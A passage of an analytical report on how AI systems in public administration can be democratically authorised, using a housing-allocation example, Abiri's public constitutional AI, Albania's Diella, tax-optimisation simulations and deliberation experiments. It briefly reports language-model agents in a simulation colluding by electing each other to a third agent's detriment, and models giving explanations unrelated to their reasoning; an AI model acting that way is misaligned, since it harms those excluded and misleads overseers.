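Their framework permits much automation, but it seems to exclude the housing system that learned its own weights from past cases. They say that AI should not determine an agency's goals or choose between contested policies, and a system that sets how much illness counts relative to overcrowding does that. A program that applies weights chosen by a legislature would fit the framework more easily.

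Proponents of this view also worry about who might later control these systems. An obedient bureaucracy serves a bad government as efficiently as a good one, so they suggest testing whether a hostile new government or an invader could quickly turn a system against the public. An official asked to remove a minority from the housing list might refuse, or at least leak the order, but if no such officials work with the system, the government would only have to change a setting.

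### A public constitution for AI

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes giving citizens a say earlier, when developers train the models. Abiri starts from the AI company Anthropic's method of writing a list of principles, called a constitution, and training its Claude models to follow it. He thinks this makes a model's general principles easier to examine, but that people still cannot follow how the model reaches a particular decision. He also objects that a private company has chosen the principles for communities that never authorised it to do so.

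Under his scheme, each country would write its own AI constitution, and developers would have to use it in training every leading model that operates there, whether a company or the state runs it. The process would have four stages:

1. The government teaches the public about AI and what a constitution for it would do.
2. Citizens put forward ideas and concerns through hearings, assemblies and online consultations.
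3. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives drafts the text, largely in private so that they can bargain.
4. The public debates the draft and ratifies it, perhaps by referendum.

Principles such as fairness are too abstract to settle many cases, so Abiri adds a form of case law, borrowing from work by Quan Chen and Amy Zhang. Suppose a lending system has denied loans to qualified applicants from minority neighbourhoods more often than to white applicants with similar finances. A ruling that this breached the constitution would go into a collection of precedents. Developers would train later models on them, and the explanation of a model's decision could include the most relevant precedents.

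The scheme would give an AI authority much of the authorisation it now lacks, and a ratified text would give people something definite to argue about. But the scheme would only weakly control individual decisions. Lazar points out that the principles in Anthropic's first constitution overlapped, conflicted and were not ranked, so the model did most of the interpreting itself, and a text negotiated by a whole nation might well be vaguer. A model can also cite a precedent that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Abiri acknowledges that developers could not simply retrain a model each time a court found it in breach. He presents the scheme as a thought experiment that assumes the training method works as its developers claim. He also doubts that any AI, public or private, can take part in the shared debate and judgment that make law legitimate, which suggests that his constitution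 would reduce the problem without removing it.

### AI politicians

In *The Perfect Politician* (2024), the philosopher Theodore Lechterman examines several ideas for bringing AI into politics and shows that they rest on different assumptions about why democracy is valuable. People who value elections because they tend to produce good policy have reason to welcome an AI politician that produces better policy. But those who value elections for making citizens equals would want to know who built the politician, who can instruct it and whether voters can remove it.

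In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's online services portal, as a minister who would take over decisions on public tenders and rid them of corruption. But the president's decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and critics objected that Albania's constitution reserves ministerial posts for people who could sit in parliament. Rama described the transfer of tender decisions as gradual, and at the launch the government did not explain what human oversight Diella would have. The announcement gave Diella a title and set out a plan, but it is much less clear that it gave Diella the power to make binding decisions.

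Diella is formally more accountable than many less conspicuous systems, because the decree makes the prime minister, an elected politician, answerable for it. But knowing that the prime minister is responsible does not help a losing bidder find out which criteria the system applied or who wrote them. It also does little to reassure anyone who suspects the government of influencing tenders, since the same government controls the software. A corrupt minister can be sent to prison, but if Diella favoured a well-connected firm, investigators would have to look for the people who configured it. The claim that a machine cannot take bribes might also make the public less inclined to question the result.

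### When a majority wants its own way of life

Suppose a party promises to put married couples at the top of the housing list because it believes marriage is the best way to live. It wins a fair election, passes the law and publishes the system's settings. Everyone had equal influence, the mandate was explicit and the audit trail is complete. Citizens seem to have democratically authorised something that a liberal state must not do.

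Defenders can answer that authorisation is not meant to be sufficient. It settles who may exercise power, but Lazar holds that power must also serve justified ends and follow proper procedures. Stone and Mittelstadt still require public reason for constitutional essentials, so a majority could not authorise a system that denied members of one religion a fair hearing. This protects the unmarried mother only if her place in the housing queue counts as a constitutional essential, and on their narrow reading of the term it may not.

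The values behind authorisation also limit what a majority can authorise. If citizens are entitled to vote because they are equals, they cannot consistently use the vote to make some citizens inferior. This rules out taking the vote from a minority, or hiding a system's settings from the people it disadvantages. The argument is less decisive against the marriage rule, whose supporters will say that they respect unmarried people and merely want to encourage marriage. Explaining why the rule still insults unmarried people seems to require Larmore's argument from respect, or something like it.

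Publicity and resistance give the losers some practical protection. Unmarried tenants who can see the rule can campaign against it, win over married voters who dislike it and try to repeal it at the next election, and there are enough of them to have a chance. But a small religious community that needs larger flats may lose every vote for decades, even if its members have equal influence. Madison's hope that majorities will keep shifting does not help a group that no majority needs. Such groups need the protection of rights that an ordinary majority cannot repeal, and of courts that can order the authority to change the system.

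## Can shared goals be turned into an objective function?

Suppose the city council votes unanimously to house as many people in need as it can with the rooms it has. A devout grandmother and a young man who wants no ties can both endorse that goal. But the AI system cannot act on it until someone decides what to count and, if there are several things, how much weight to give each. Councillors who agreed on the goal may disagree about these choices, and some may not realise they disagree until the city offers people rooms.

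### Counting people or counting households

The authority has a building with 120 empty rooms that it can divide as it likes. A family home uses four rooms and houses six people, while a single flat uses one room and houses one person. The authority could house 30 households and 180 people by creating only family homes, or 120 households and 120 people by creating only single flats.

Each plan is a sensible reading of "as many as it can". A councillor who counts people will point out that family homes help 60 more of them. Another will answer that the waiting list consists of households, and that a woman who lives alone needs a home as much as a family does. Neither relies on a theory of how to live, but the council's choice between these two ways of counting determines whether the homes go to large families or to people who live alone.

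The council could compromise by counting both people and households housed, with a weight of *w* on people and 1 − *w* on households, where *w* is between 0 and 1. A room in a family home houses 1.5 people and a quarter of a household, so it scores 1.5*w* + 0.25(1 − *w*), or 0.25 + 1.25*w*. A room used as a single flat houses one person and one household, so it scores 1 whatever the weight. The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.6.

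At a weight of 0.59, a room in a family home scores 0.9875 and the system creates 120 single flats. At 0.61, the room scores 1.0125 and the system creates 30 family homes. This small change reassigns every room in the building, and nobody who gets a home at one weight would get one at the other. A councillor would probably struggle to explain to those who missed out why 0.61 was right and 0.59 wrong.

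The result is all or nothing because the thirtieth family home adds as much to the score as the first. If family homes score even slightly higher, the system creates only family homes. An official would probably have split the building, out of a vague sense that both groups should get something, but the formula doesn't account for that unless someone writes it in.

Agencies face a similar choice when they decide what a system should predict. In a study included in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), Vajiac, Frey and colleagues worked with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on rental assistance for people facing eviction. Such programmes usually pay whoever applies first. The researchers instead ranked people by risk of future homelessness, and report that their system beat simpler ways of setting priorities by at least 20 percent. That is a gain if homelessness is the right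 target, but someone who would avoid homelessness by moving back in with a violent relative could score low.

An agency that has chosen to focus on homelessness must still decide whether to help those at greatest risk or those who would benefit most. *Street-Level AI* (2025) describes a test, using data from St. Louis, in which language models decide which of two households gets transitional housing (long-term housing with support) and which gets emergency shelter. Suppose transitional housing would cut the first household's chance of needing help again from 80 to 70 percent, and the second's from 50 to 20 percent. The second household would benefit more even though the first is at greater risk.

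### Reserving rooms for each group

The council could avoid the all-or-nothing result by reserving at least 48 rooms for each type of home. The weight would then affect only the remaining 24 rooms.

| Weight on people | Rooms reserved for each type | Family homes | Single flats | Households housed | People housed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | None | 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.61 | None | 30 | 0 | 30 | 180 |
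| 0.59 | 48 | 12 | 72 | 84 | 144 |
| 0.61 | 48 | 18 | 48 | 66 | 156 |

With this floor, the authority houses fewer people or households. If the council cares only about people, so that *w* is 1, the authority houses 156 people instead of 180. If it cares only about households, the authority houses 84 households instead of 120.

Someone also has to justify setting the floor at 48, which is no more obvious a choice than a weight of 0.6. But a mistake about the floor does less damage. If the council raises it by four rooms, at most four rooms are reallocated, whereas a small change in the weight could reallocate all 120.

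### Giving more weight to those who have least

Economists often write a government's goal as a social welfare function, a formula that combines how well off each person is into one number for the whole society. One common version has a parameter, *ρ*, for inequality aversion. A person with welfare *u* adds *u*^(1 − *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*) to the total, or the natural logarithm of *u* when *ρ* is 1. When *ρ* is 0, the formula adds up everyone's welfare. As *ρ* rises, gains to the worst off count for more, and at very high values they are almost all that counts.

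Suppose the authority scores living conditions and can afford to improve one home. It can raise the score of a family in a damp basement from 2 to 4, or of a family in a decent flat from 8 to 11. With no inequality aversion, it chooses the flat, because a gain of 3 is larger than a gain of 2. When *ρ* is 1, improving the basement adds about 0.69 to the total and improving the flat adds about 0.32, so it chooses the basement. The choice switches when *ρ* is about 0.35. Reasonable people can disagree about *ρ*, just as they can about *w*. They can also doubt that a score of 2 means the same thing for both families.

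In the 120-room building, inequality aversion changes nothing if the formula treats each person as simply housed or not housed. The council could apply it to groups instead. Suppose the waiting list consists of exactly 30 families of six and 120 single people, and the council cares about the share of each group that gets a home. With *ρ* at 1, the system would maximise:

(30 + 150*w*) × ln(share of families housed) + 120 × ln(share of single people housed)

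The number in front of each logarithm is the score that group would earn if it got the whole building. The best plan divides the rooms in proportion to those two numbers. Families get 59.6 rooms at a weight of 0.59 and 60.4 at a weight of 0.61. Rounded to whole homes, both weights produce 15 family homes and 60 single flats, so the sudden switch disappears.

If only people count, this formula gives families 72 rooms, as the floor of 48 did. It therefore protects single people without a quota. But it would be much harder to explain to a refused applicant. Someone also still had to choose to group applicants into families and single people rather than by illness or age.

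### What Arrow's theorem shows

The council might hope to avoid these choices by asking citizens for their priorities and combining the answers. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has limits. He considered methods that take each person's ranking of some options and produce a consistent ranking for society. It seems reasonable to ask four things of such a method:

1. It should work whatever rankings people hold.
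2. If everyone prefers one option to another, society should too.
3. Society's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.
4. No one person's preferences should always decide the result.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method can satisfy all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, can go round in circles. Suppose three councillors rank illness, overcrowding and waiting time as grounds for priority:

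- The first prefers illness, then overcrowding, then waiting time.
- The second prefers overcrowding, then waiting time, then illness.
- The third prefers waiting time, then illness, then overcrowding.

Two of three voters rank reducing illness above reducing overcrowding, two rank reducing overcrowding above shortening waiting times, and two rank shortening waiting times above reducing illness. Each goal loses to another by majority vote, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

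A public may still have a common goal for a system to pursue. The theorem shows only that no method works for every possible set of rankings, and citizens who mostly agree may never run into the problem. It also doesn't apply to a choice between two options, such as all family homes and all single flats. A vote on how many rooms to give families can also work well. If each voter has a favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it, the middle voter's favourite beats every alternative.

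Arrow's proof also assumes that the method uses only people's rankings. If the authority may also compare how much different people gain or lose, as a welfare function does, it can avoid the theorem's result, but it then has to defend those comparisons. The council can therefore still write an objective function. But when citizens rank several priorities differently, it cannot claim that the function simply reflects what the public wants, because the result also depends on the method used to combine their views.

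### Optimising a tax system

Taxation looks like an easier case because money already has a unit. Mökander and Schroeder (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, imagine a country where almost everyone wants less economic inequality and an AI system sets taxes to achieve it. They admit that such a consensus is very unlikely, but assume it to find out what problems would remain. They don't recommend the system.

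Before the system started, policymakers would choose its goal function, which would probably combine several measures of inequality in income and wealth. They would also choose what the system could change, such as tax rates, exemptions and credits, and which data it could use. The system would then try different taxes on different groups, observe how people responded, and keep adjusting them.

Even a consensus on equality does not settle the goal function, because some people want equal outcomes and others want equal opportunities. Mökander and Schroeder observe that money is easier to record than how people use it or the well-being it brings them, so engineers will be tempted to choose whatever is recorded. And because a system takes into account only its goal and constraints, one designed only to reduce inequality could make the rich poorer without helping anyone. Mökander and Schroeder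 suggest that Rawls's maximin principle, which seeks to do the best for the worst-off, could be one safeguard.

Mökander and Schroeder worry mainly about a system that works exactly as intended. They think it would crowd out competing values such as individual freedom, and would override people's sense that they owe taxes to one another by treating taxpayers as a means of reaching a target. They also think it would undermine the idea that people determine their own lives, because a system that learns to influence what people want also influences the goals it is supposed to serve.

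The worry about competing values applies to any objective function, including the housing formula, which gives no value to keeping a child near her school. The other two worries are less of a problem for the housing authority, as long as it applies a fixed formula and does not experiment on its applicants. Mökander and Schroeder also point out that chance and official discretion have always softened the effect of laws. People may not discover that they dislike a policy until a machine carries it out in full.

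They still see a benefit for democracy, because AI-driven optimisation requires a government to state its goals explicitly and formally, which opens them to public debate. Most citizens could argue about the kind of equality the tax system should pursue, even if few could follow how it works.

The housing example supports this. Nobody had to choose between people and households while the goal was "as many people in need as it can", but writing the formula required an explicit choice. If the council published only the number 0.59, though, citizens would learn very little, because they could not see that 0.61 would give every room to different people. To make debate possible, the council would have to publish what each setting does.

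### Experiments with simulated economies

*The AI Economist* (2020) tested tax optimisation in a simulation, training simulated workers and a simulated government together so that each adapted to the other. It reported a 16 percent better trade-off between equality and productivity than existing tax models, including a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. But when human participants took part, the trade-off was similar to that under Saez's formula.

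Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) extended this work in *The AI Economist*. Their workers gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses, while the government learned to set tax rates. As a check, they first tried a simple economy in which Saez's formula gives the best answer. The learned taxes matched it to within statistical noise, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). In the more complex economy with four workers, the learned taxes beat Saez's by 8 percent on one measure of social welfare and by 12 percent on another. The survey also notes that this kind of training is unstable, because the government and the workers keep changing the problem the other must solve.

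The first measure averaged the workers' utilities, giving more weight to low earners. The second multiplied equality by productivity. Saez's tax always scored higher than a simplified version of the US federal income tax under the first measure, but the federal tax often scored higher under the second. A government could therefore reverse its ranking of the two taxes by changing its definition of welfare, without learning anything new about the economy.

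Zheng and colleagues also write that the learned tax schedules were too complex to explain intuitively, which would be a serious problem if citizens had to authorise them. They say the results are not ready for real policy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), does not endorse using its learned policies either.

More recent projects use language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers, with personalities and incomes based on US census data, and had a small language model propose tax rates. The proposals came within 10 to 35 percent of the best result from Saez's approach. But the researchers had already defined "best" by weighting each worker's utility by one divided by income, so the utility of someone earning twice as much counted half as much. The language model searched for good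 tax rates under that rule and could not change it.

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to do without such a rule. Their language model read data about 50 simulated households and set tax rates meant to balance equality and productivity. They present this as a way to design policy "without reliance on contentious welfare calculations", but they judged the results by multiplying equality by productivity, which is itself such a calculation. The model chose the rates without any written statement of how much equality was worth. A public body that adopted this approach would lose the benefit that Mökander and Schroeder hope for, because citizens would have no stated weights to debate.

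Tests can show what a language model favours when nobody has told it how to weigh competing goals. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 20 leading models to divide tasks, which represented job opportunities, among 12 smaller language models of different ability. Most of the 20 favoured efficiency and divided the tasks very unequally. Limiting the length of their answers made the division more unequal, while threats or temptations in the instructions made it more equal. An engineer who shortened the answers to save money might therefore also change who got the work.

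The study also shows how hard it is to write a formula that rewards the right thing. Shi and colleagues multiplied equality by efficiency so that a high score would require both. The best model scored 30.1, while a simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5. But a rule that pursued efficiency and left the shares extremely unequal scored 31.2, also beating every model. Choosing recipients at random beat 15 of the 20 models. Newer models may do better, and sharing out puzzles is very different from allocating homes, but anyone who used this score to choose a housing system would first have to defend the formula.

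### Policies that leave nobody worse off

If people can't agree on how to weight their goals, a government could look for policies that are better without any weighting. One policy is Pareto superior to another if it makes something better and nothing worse. In *A Tale of Two Automated States*, Bello y Villarino asks whether officials should still be free to choose the inferior policy once an AI system can identify a superior one. He mentions a computer model of Barcelona that reportedly predicted the city's limited-traffic blocks would barely reduce air pollution, although cleaner air was one of the reasons for creating them.

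Bello y Villarino would let officials choose a policy that such a system ranked as inferior, but they would have to give fuller reasons than usual, run their own choice through the system and normally publish the results. He would impose these duties only where the system's predictions had proved reliable over several years of real use, since a system that explains the past well may still predict badly. This seems a sensible compromise. Officials could still approve a flood defence mainly to reassure frightened residents, but they would have to state that reason publicly.

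The principle helps less with the 120 rooms. Family homes house more people and single flats house more households, so neither plan is better on both counts, and neither is any mixture that fills the building. As with two families who want the same flat, the principle rules out little beyond leaving rooms empty.

Which policy counts as superior also depends on which indicators the government includes. Bello y Villarino defines a superior policy as one that makes none of the chosen indicators worse. If the council counted only people housed, a building full of family homes would be superior to every alternative, and officials would have to give special reasons for creating even one flat for a single person. An indicator can also improve while some people end up worse off. The number of people housed might rise even though the council had moved a disabled tenant to a flat she could not enter.

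### Rights as fixed limits

The council can protect the disabled tenant by forbidding the system to move her to an unsuitable flat, whatever the gain elsewhere. Giving her needs a high weight doesn't guarantee this protection. If the formula deducts ten points for such a move, the system will still move her whenever that gains eleven points somewhere else.

Bello y Villarino ranks a system's objectives, with constitutional limits first, then the priorities of higher levels of government, and finally the choices of the official in charge. In his example, a plan raises standards for almost every pupil but leaves children in remote communities without free schooling. If the constitution promises free education to all, officials must reject the plan even if it excludes only one child.

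Fixed limits can hide good options as well as bad ones. Bello y Villarino imagines a system that may recommend only policies that reduce inequality between pupils. It would never show officials a plan that helped rich and poor pupils equally, even if the officials could reduce inequality in some other way. He would let the system show such plans as long as it clearly marked the limit they break. That works for officials comparing policies, but an AI authority that issues binding refusals should not be able to set aside a person's right just by stating that it has done so.

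Limits can also conflict. If two applicants in wheelchairs each have a right to a ground-floor flat and only one such flat is available, any decision the system makes will violate a limit. An absolute right to a home would fail in the same way in a city with too few homes. Fixed limits work best for things the authority can always do, such as ignoring an applicant's race or giving reasons for a refusal.

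When an agency instructs a language model in prose, the model will probably follow the limits it is given, but it might not. The agency can enforce some limits much more reliably by checking the model's decisions with an ordinary program. For example, a program can easily block the offer of a third-floor flat without a lift to someone in a wheelchair. People would still have to check whether a refusal letter gives an adequate reason, because that is hard to check with a program.

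### Floors for each group

A floor protects people whom the objective function would otherwise leave out, such as single applicants when the weight is above 0.6. However, it reduces the number of homes, and someone has to decide which groups it covers. A floor for families and single people doesn't protect couples or any group that nobody thought of. If too few families apply, a rigid floor will leave homes empty while single people wait. The council can avoid this by releasing unclaimed homes after a few months.

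Floors are the easiest constraint to apply to a model instructed in prose, because a simple program can keep count instead of the model and withhold the last reserved rooms from everyone else. The model could still favour certain families within the reserved share, and checking that the floor was met would not reveal this.

### Weights that legislators set and renew

If legislators set the weights themselves, an engineer or supplier no longer makes the choice between people and households. Legislators should vote on outcomes, as they might vote on the two policies for detaining defendants before trial. A councillor can understand a choice between 84 households and 66 far more easily than a choice between weights of 0.59 and 0.61.

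Exact weights can make political agreement harder. Parties can often agree to help "those in greatest need" because each can hope that the phrase covers its own supporters. An exact weight makes it clear in advance who will lose, so a council that must agree on one may agree on nothing and leave the building empty. Separate decisions can also conflict. In one of Bello y Villarino's examples, one system recommends how much to spend on detecting tax fraud and another how much to spend on encouraging people to pay, but the budget cannot cover both, so someone has to consider the two together.

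An expiry date cancels a weight after, say, three years unless legislators renew it. This prevents an old compromise from applying to a city whose population has changed. But families plan around the rules, and a family that has waited two years could lose its place when the rules change. Legislators may also renew the weights without reading them. The law must specify what happens if legislators fail to act, because otherwise the managers will decide.

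Legislators cannot give a goal a weight of 0.6 in a model that takes its instructions in prose. Managers can only infer from test cases how much weight the model gives each goal, and they would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier updated it. Permission to use such a model should therefore expire with each new version as well as on a fixed date.

It may be better to have the language model extract facts from the files, such as the number of people in a household, and have a published formula weigh them. Applicants could correct the extracted facts. This keeps the weights visible, but it loses details that the formula doesn't include, such as the foster carer's need for a spare room.

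### Keeping matters of conscience out

Some subjects may not belong in an objective function at all. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, argue that public institutions should not adopt, fund or use AI systems that intrude on conscience. They define conscience broadly, to include the family, religious, educational and cultural life in which people form their convictions. They rely on American cases such as *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that schools could not force Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, and *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), in which it let Amish parents withdraw their children from school before sixteen.

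Mei and Broyde acknowledge that these cases do not concern AI. Their argument fits systems that try to shape people, such as the mental-health chatbots some school districts have given to pupils, but it fits a housing authority's system less well. Every housing system must decide who belongs to a household. That affects family life, so a ban on intruding there could rule out the whole system. Officials would then make the same decisions by hand and intrude just as much.

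A narrower exclusion is more workable. The system would be allowed to record that six relatives want to live together, but not to judge whether their religious reasons were sincere or worthwhile. If the law made anything depend on those reasons, a trained official would hear the claim. This would stop the state from using a machine to grade people's beliefs, but hearings would be slow and the official could be prejudiced. In *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018), another case that Mei and Broyde cite, the Supreme Court found that members of a state commission had shown hostility to a baker's religion.

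Excluding religion can also put religious people at a disadvantage, for example if the system gives points for living near work but gives no points for living near a mosque. The authority could instead let each applicant name one place that matters to them without saying why. A mosque, a gym and a grandmother's house would then count equally.

A model that reads letters makes any exclusion harder to enforce. An applicant may mention her faith in the same sentence as her asthma, and telling the model to ignore her faith does not guarantee that it will. A clerk or another program could remove such passages first, but either would sometimes remove medical facts too, or miss a less obvious reference such as the name of a school.

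### Which view the housing example favours

The example does the most damage to the simplest form of the permissive view. The council gave the authority a lawful mandate and the system carried it out without error, but an engineer who chose 0.61 over 0.59 would have decided who got every room. A defender can reply that the mandate should have included the weight. The reply is good, but it moves the permissive view much closer to democratic authorisation.

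Public reason is better at ruling out bad justifications than at settling which weight to use. A council may choose a weight of 0.61 because it wants to house more people, but not because it thinks God favours large families. It may also choose 0.59 because every household has an equal claim to a home, so public reason leaves both weights open. Each weight favours some ways of living, as the sceptics say, but the council can defend either one without claiming that those ways are better. The example therefore does not show that neutrality of justification is impossible.

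The results favour democratic authorisation overall, because reasonable people can defend several weights and someone has to be entitled to choose. But a vote is not enough by itself. In one of Karten and colleagues' simulations, three language models acting as workers elected the planner who set their taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. This is poor evidence about real voters, but the same thing could happen in the city. If most voters lived in large families, they could set the weight at 1 every year, and single people would depend on the floor for any rooms at all. The floor would protect them only if the majority could not vote to remove it.

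## Can a public find out which goals it shares?

Before the council sets a weight for its housing system, it could ask residents what they want the system to achieve. Researchers have tried several ways of asking such questions, mostly to find rules for chatbots and experimental games. Participants often agreed with one another, but it is less clear how a public agency could use that agreement.

### Three ways to look for agreement

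The council could add up preferences by having residents vote on proposals or rank them, then applying a counting rule. Agreement here means that enough people support the same option, and whoever designs the rule decides how many are enough.

Another way is deliberation, in which people exchange reasons before they decide. In a citizens' assembly, for example, organisers choose people by lot to hear evidence and discuss a public question. Agreement here means endorsing a common position after considering other views, even if it was nobody's first choice.

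The council could also ask people to choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance, which Rawls proposed as a thought experiment. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes it, the people choosing do not know their own status, race, gender, wealth or abilities, so they cannot favour themselves. Agreement here means that people would choose the same rules under these conditions. Rawls predicted they would protect the worst off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted they would maximise total welfare.

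### Voting on rules for a chatbot

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used the first method to write a constitution for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how 1,002 American adults proposed rules and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, which left 275.

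Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement. If 85 percent of each group agrees, the score is about 0.72. If 95 percent of a large group and half of a small one agree, the score is only 0.475, although the statement would easily win an ordinary vote. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own, and did not derive it from a theory of consensus.

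People agreed about most of the statements. For the median statement, the gap between "agree" and "disagree" was 75 percent of all votes cast. The public constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's and emphasized impartiality and accessibility more. A model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on nine measures than a model trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics.

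Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed its principles, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also points out. They left the model to decide what to do when principles conflicted. A housing authority that copied this method would learn that residents value both family life and equal treatment, but not how much weight its system should give each when they conflict.

Companies have continued to collect public input. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that over 1,000 people worldwide largely agreed with the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and that the company made changes where they disagreed. In a later data release, OpenAI warns that the results depend on which questions are asked, who answers them and how the answers are combined.

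### Voting on how to share money

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues asked people to vote on rules they had played under. In each round of an online game, one player received ten coins and the other three received between two and ten each. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent. A sharing rule then divided the fund.

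The researchers used simulated players that imitated people to train an AI system to design a rule for paying players that would win votes. About 2,500 people then played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal shares and 60.8 percent against a rule that paid players in proportion to what they put in. It won only 54.5 percent against a rule that paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, and did no better than that rule in the most unequal games. The AI's rule was similar to that rival, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

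These players could not have been misled by attractive wording, because they had seen how each rule affected them. But agreement in this experiment means only majority support. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour most people at a minority's expense, and suggest building protections for minorities into the system's goal. They also say that their results do not support "AI government", in which systems make policy without human intervention.

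### Deliberating through an AI mediator

The best-known experiment on AI and deliberation used a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the process had four steps:

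1. Each person privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the leading statements, which the members rank themselves.
4. Members criticise the winner, the system drafts revised versions, and the members rank those.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so the comparison does not show that the system outperforms professional mediators. Groups also moved toward agreement. The larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points on average, and in one set of groups unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent, but people who only read one another's opinions did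 not converge.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, though the evidence was marginal for three of them. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform participants, so they need to be informed already.

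Endorsing a statement is also different from sharing a goal. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records their disagreement. Every resident might accept that "some of us would put families first and others would treat all households alike", but a housing system could not use that statement as a goal.

### Choosing without knowing your place

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes five online studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants harvested trees for money, some in rich fields and some in poor ones, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could either help whoever had the worst field or maximize the total harvest by helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

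In four of the five studies, people who did not know their field were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst off. Their odds of doing so were 2.2 to 9.3 times as high, with the smaller effects in the two largest studies. The other study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect, so the veil may work only when the wording prompts people to think about fairness.

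The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked what they would choose in another, hypothetical round. In one study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off and could now gain by switching, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. This suggests that people can stick with a choice made behind the veil once they know their position, though no money depended on the second answer.

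Participants could choose between only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people favoured a mixture that guarantees a minimum for the worst off and then maximises the total. The council's floor of 48 rooms for each type of home follows much the same idea.

A more serious limit for a liberal state is that everyone in the game wanted trees, just as everyone in Koster's game wanted coins. The veil hid people's fields but not their religion or politics. The experiment therefore tested whether people would fairly divide something they all valued, not whether a devout grandmother and a young man who wants no ties could agree on what a good home is. The council could still use a veil for narrower questions, for example by asking residents to choose between family homes and single flats as if they did not know which they would need.

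### When a public body asked

None of these experiments set the goals of a public agency. The closest real case is the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which ranks patients by formula. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case, drawing on the work of the scholar David Robinson. In the early 2000s, critics asked whether the system treated elderly patients unfairly and whether it took enough account of medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates debated changes over many rounds of consultation. The resulting formula weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years.

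The transplant network's board adopts the policy, and federal regulations require it to take public comments into account, so the consultation gave patients influence but did not bind the board. Patients could object to a particular variable because they were arguing about a written formula, not about weights that a system had learned.

### Whether vague wording wins support

Suppose 95 percent of residents agree that the housing system should "treat families fairly". Sceptics will say the statement is popular because everyone can read it in their own way. A father of five takes it to mean that he will get a larger flat, and a woman who lives alone that she will get an equal chance.

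Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements attract wider support. To measure a policy's ambiguity, they asked raters whether it permits each of a set of difficult cases. The policy's ambiguity on a case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share of the raters' judgments that the policy permits it. This is 0 when the raters are unanimous, 0.64 when 80 percent of the judgments are that the policy permits the case, and 1 when the raters split evenly.

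The researchers found no tendency for ambiguous statements to win broader agreement in two large public discussions, although they had expected one. Ambiguity seemed to weaken strong support without winning over opponents. However, language models rated the statements, and the researchers had compared them with human raters on only one subject, university speech policies. The result is still good reason to doubt that ambiguity usually makes a statement popular, though it may in particular cases.

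The council's problem remains despite this finding, because someone must still interpret a vague statement, however many people support it. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and others in which different interpreters of the same AI constitution agreed only 73 percent of the time. If residents agree only on the vague version, the council cannot say that they chose what the system does.

### Minorities and missing people

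*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process behind the public constitution involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' scores partly answers this, because a statement needs support in both. But the software forms groups from voting patterns, and a small community may not get a group of its own. If 30 members of one faith all fall into a group of 300 and reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.9 and easily passes.

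People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average. The Habermas Machine gave their views 29 percent of the weight in its first statements and about 36 percent in its revised statements. Even so, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions and the minority in only 20 to 26 percent. That is not necessarily unfair, since good arguments may have changed people's minds.

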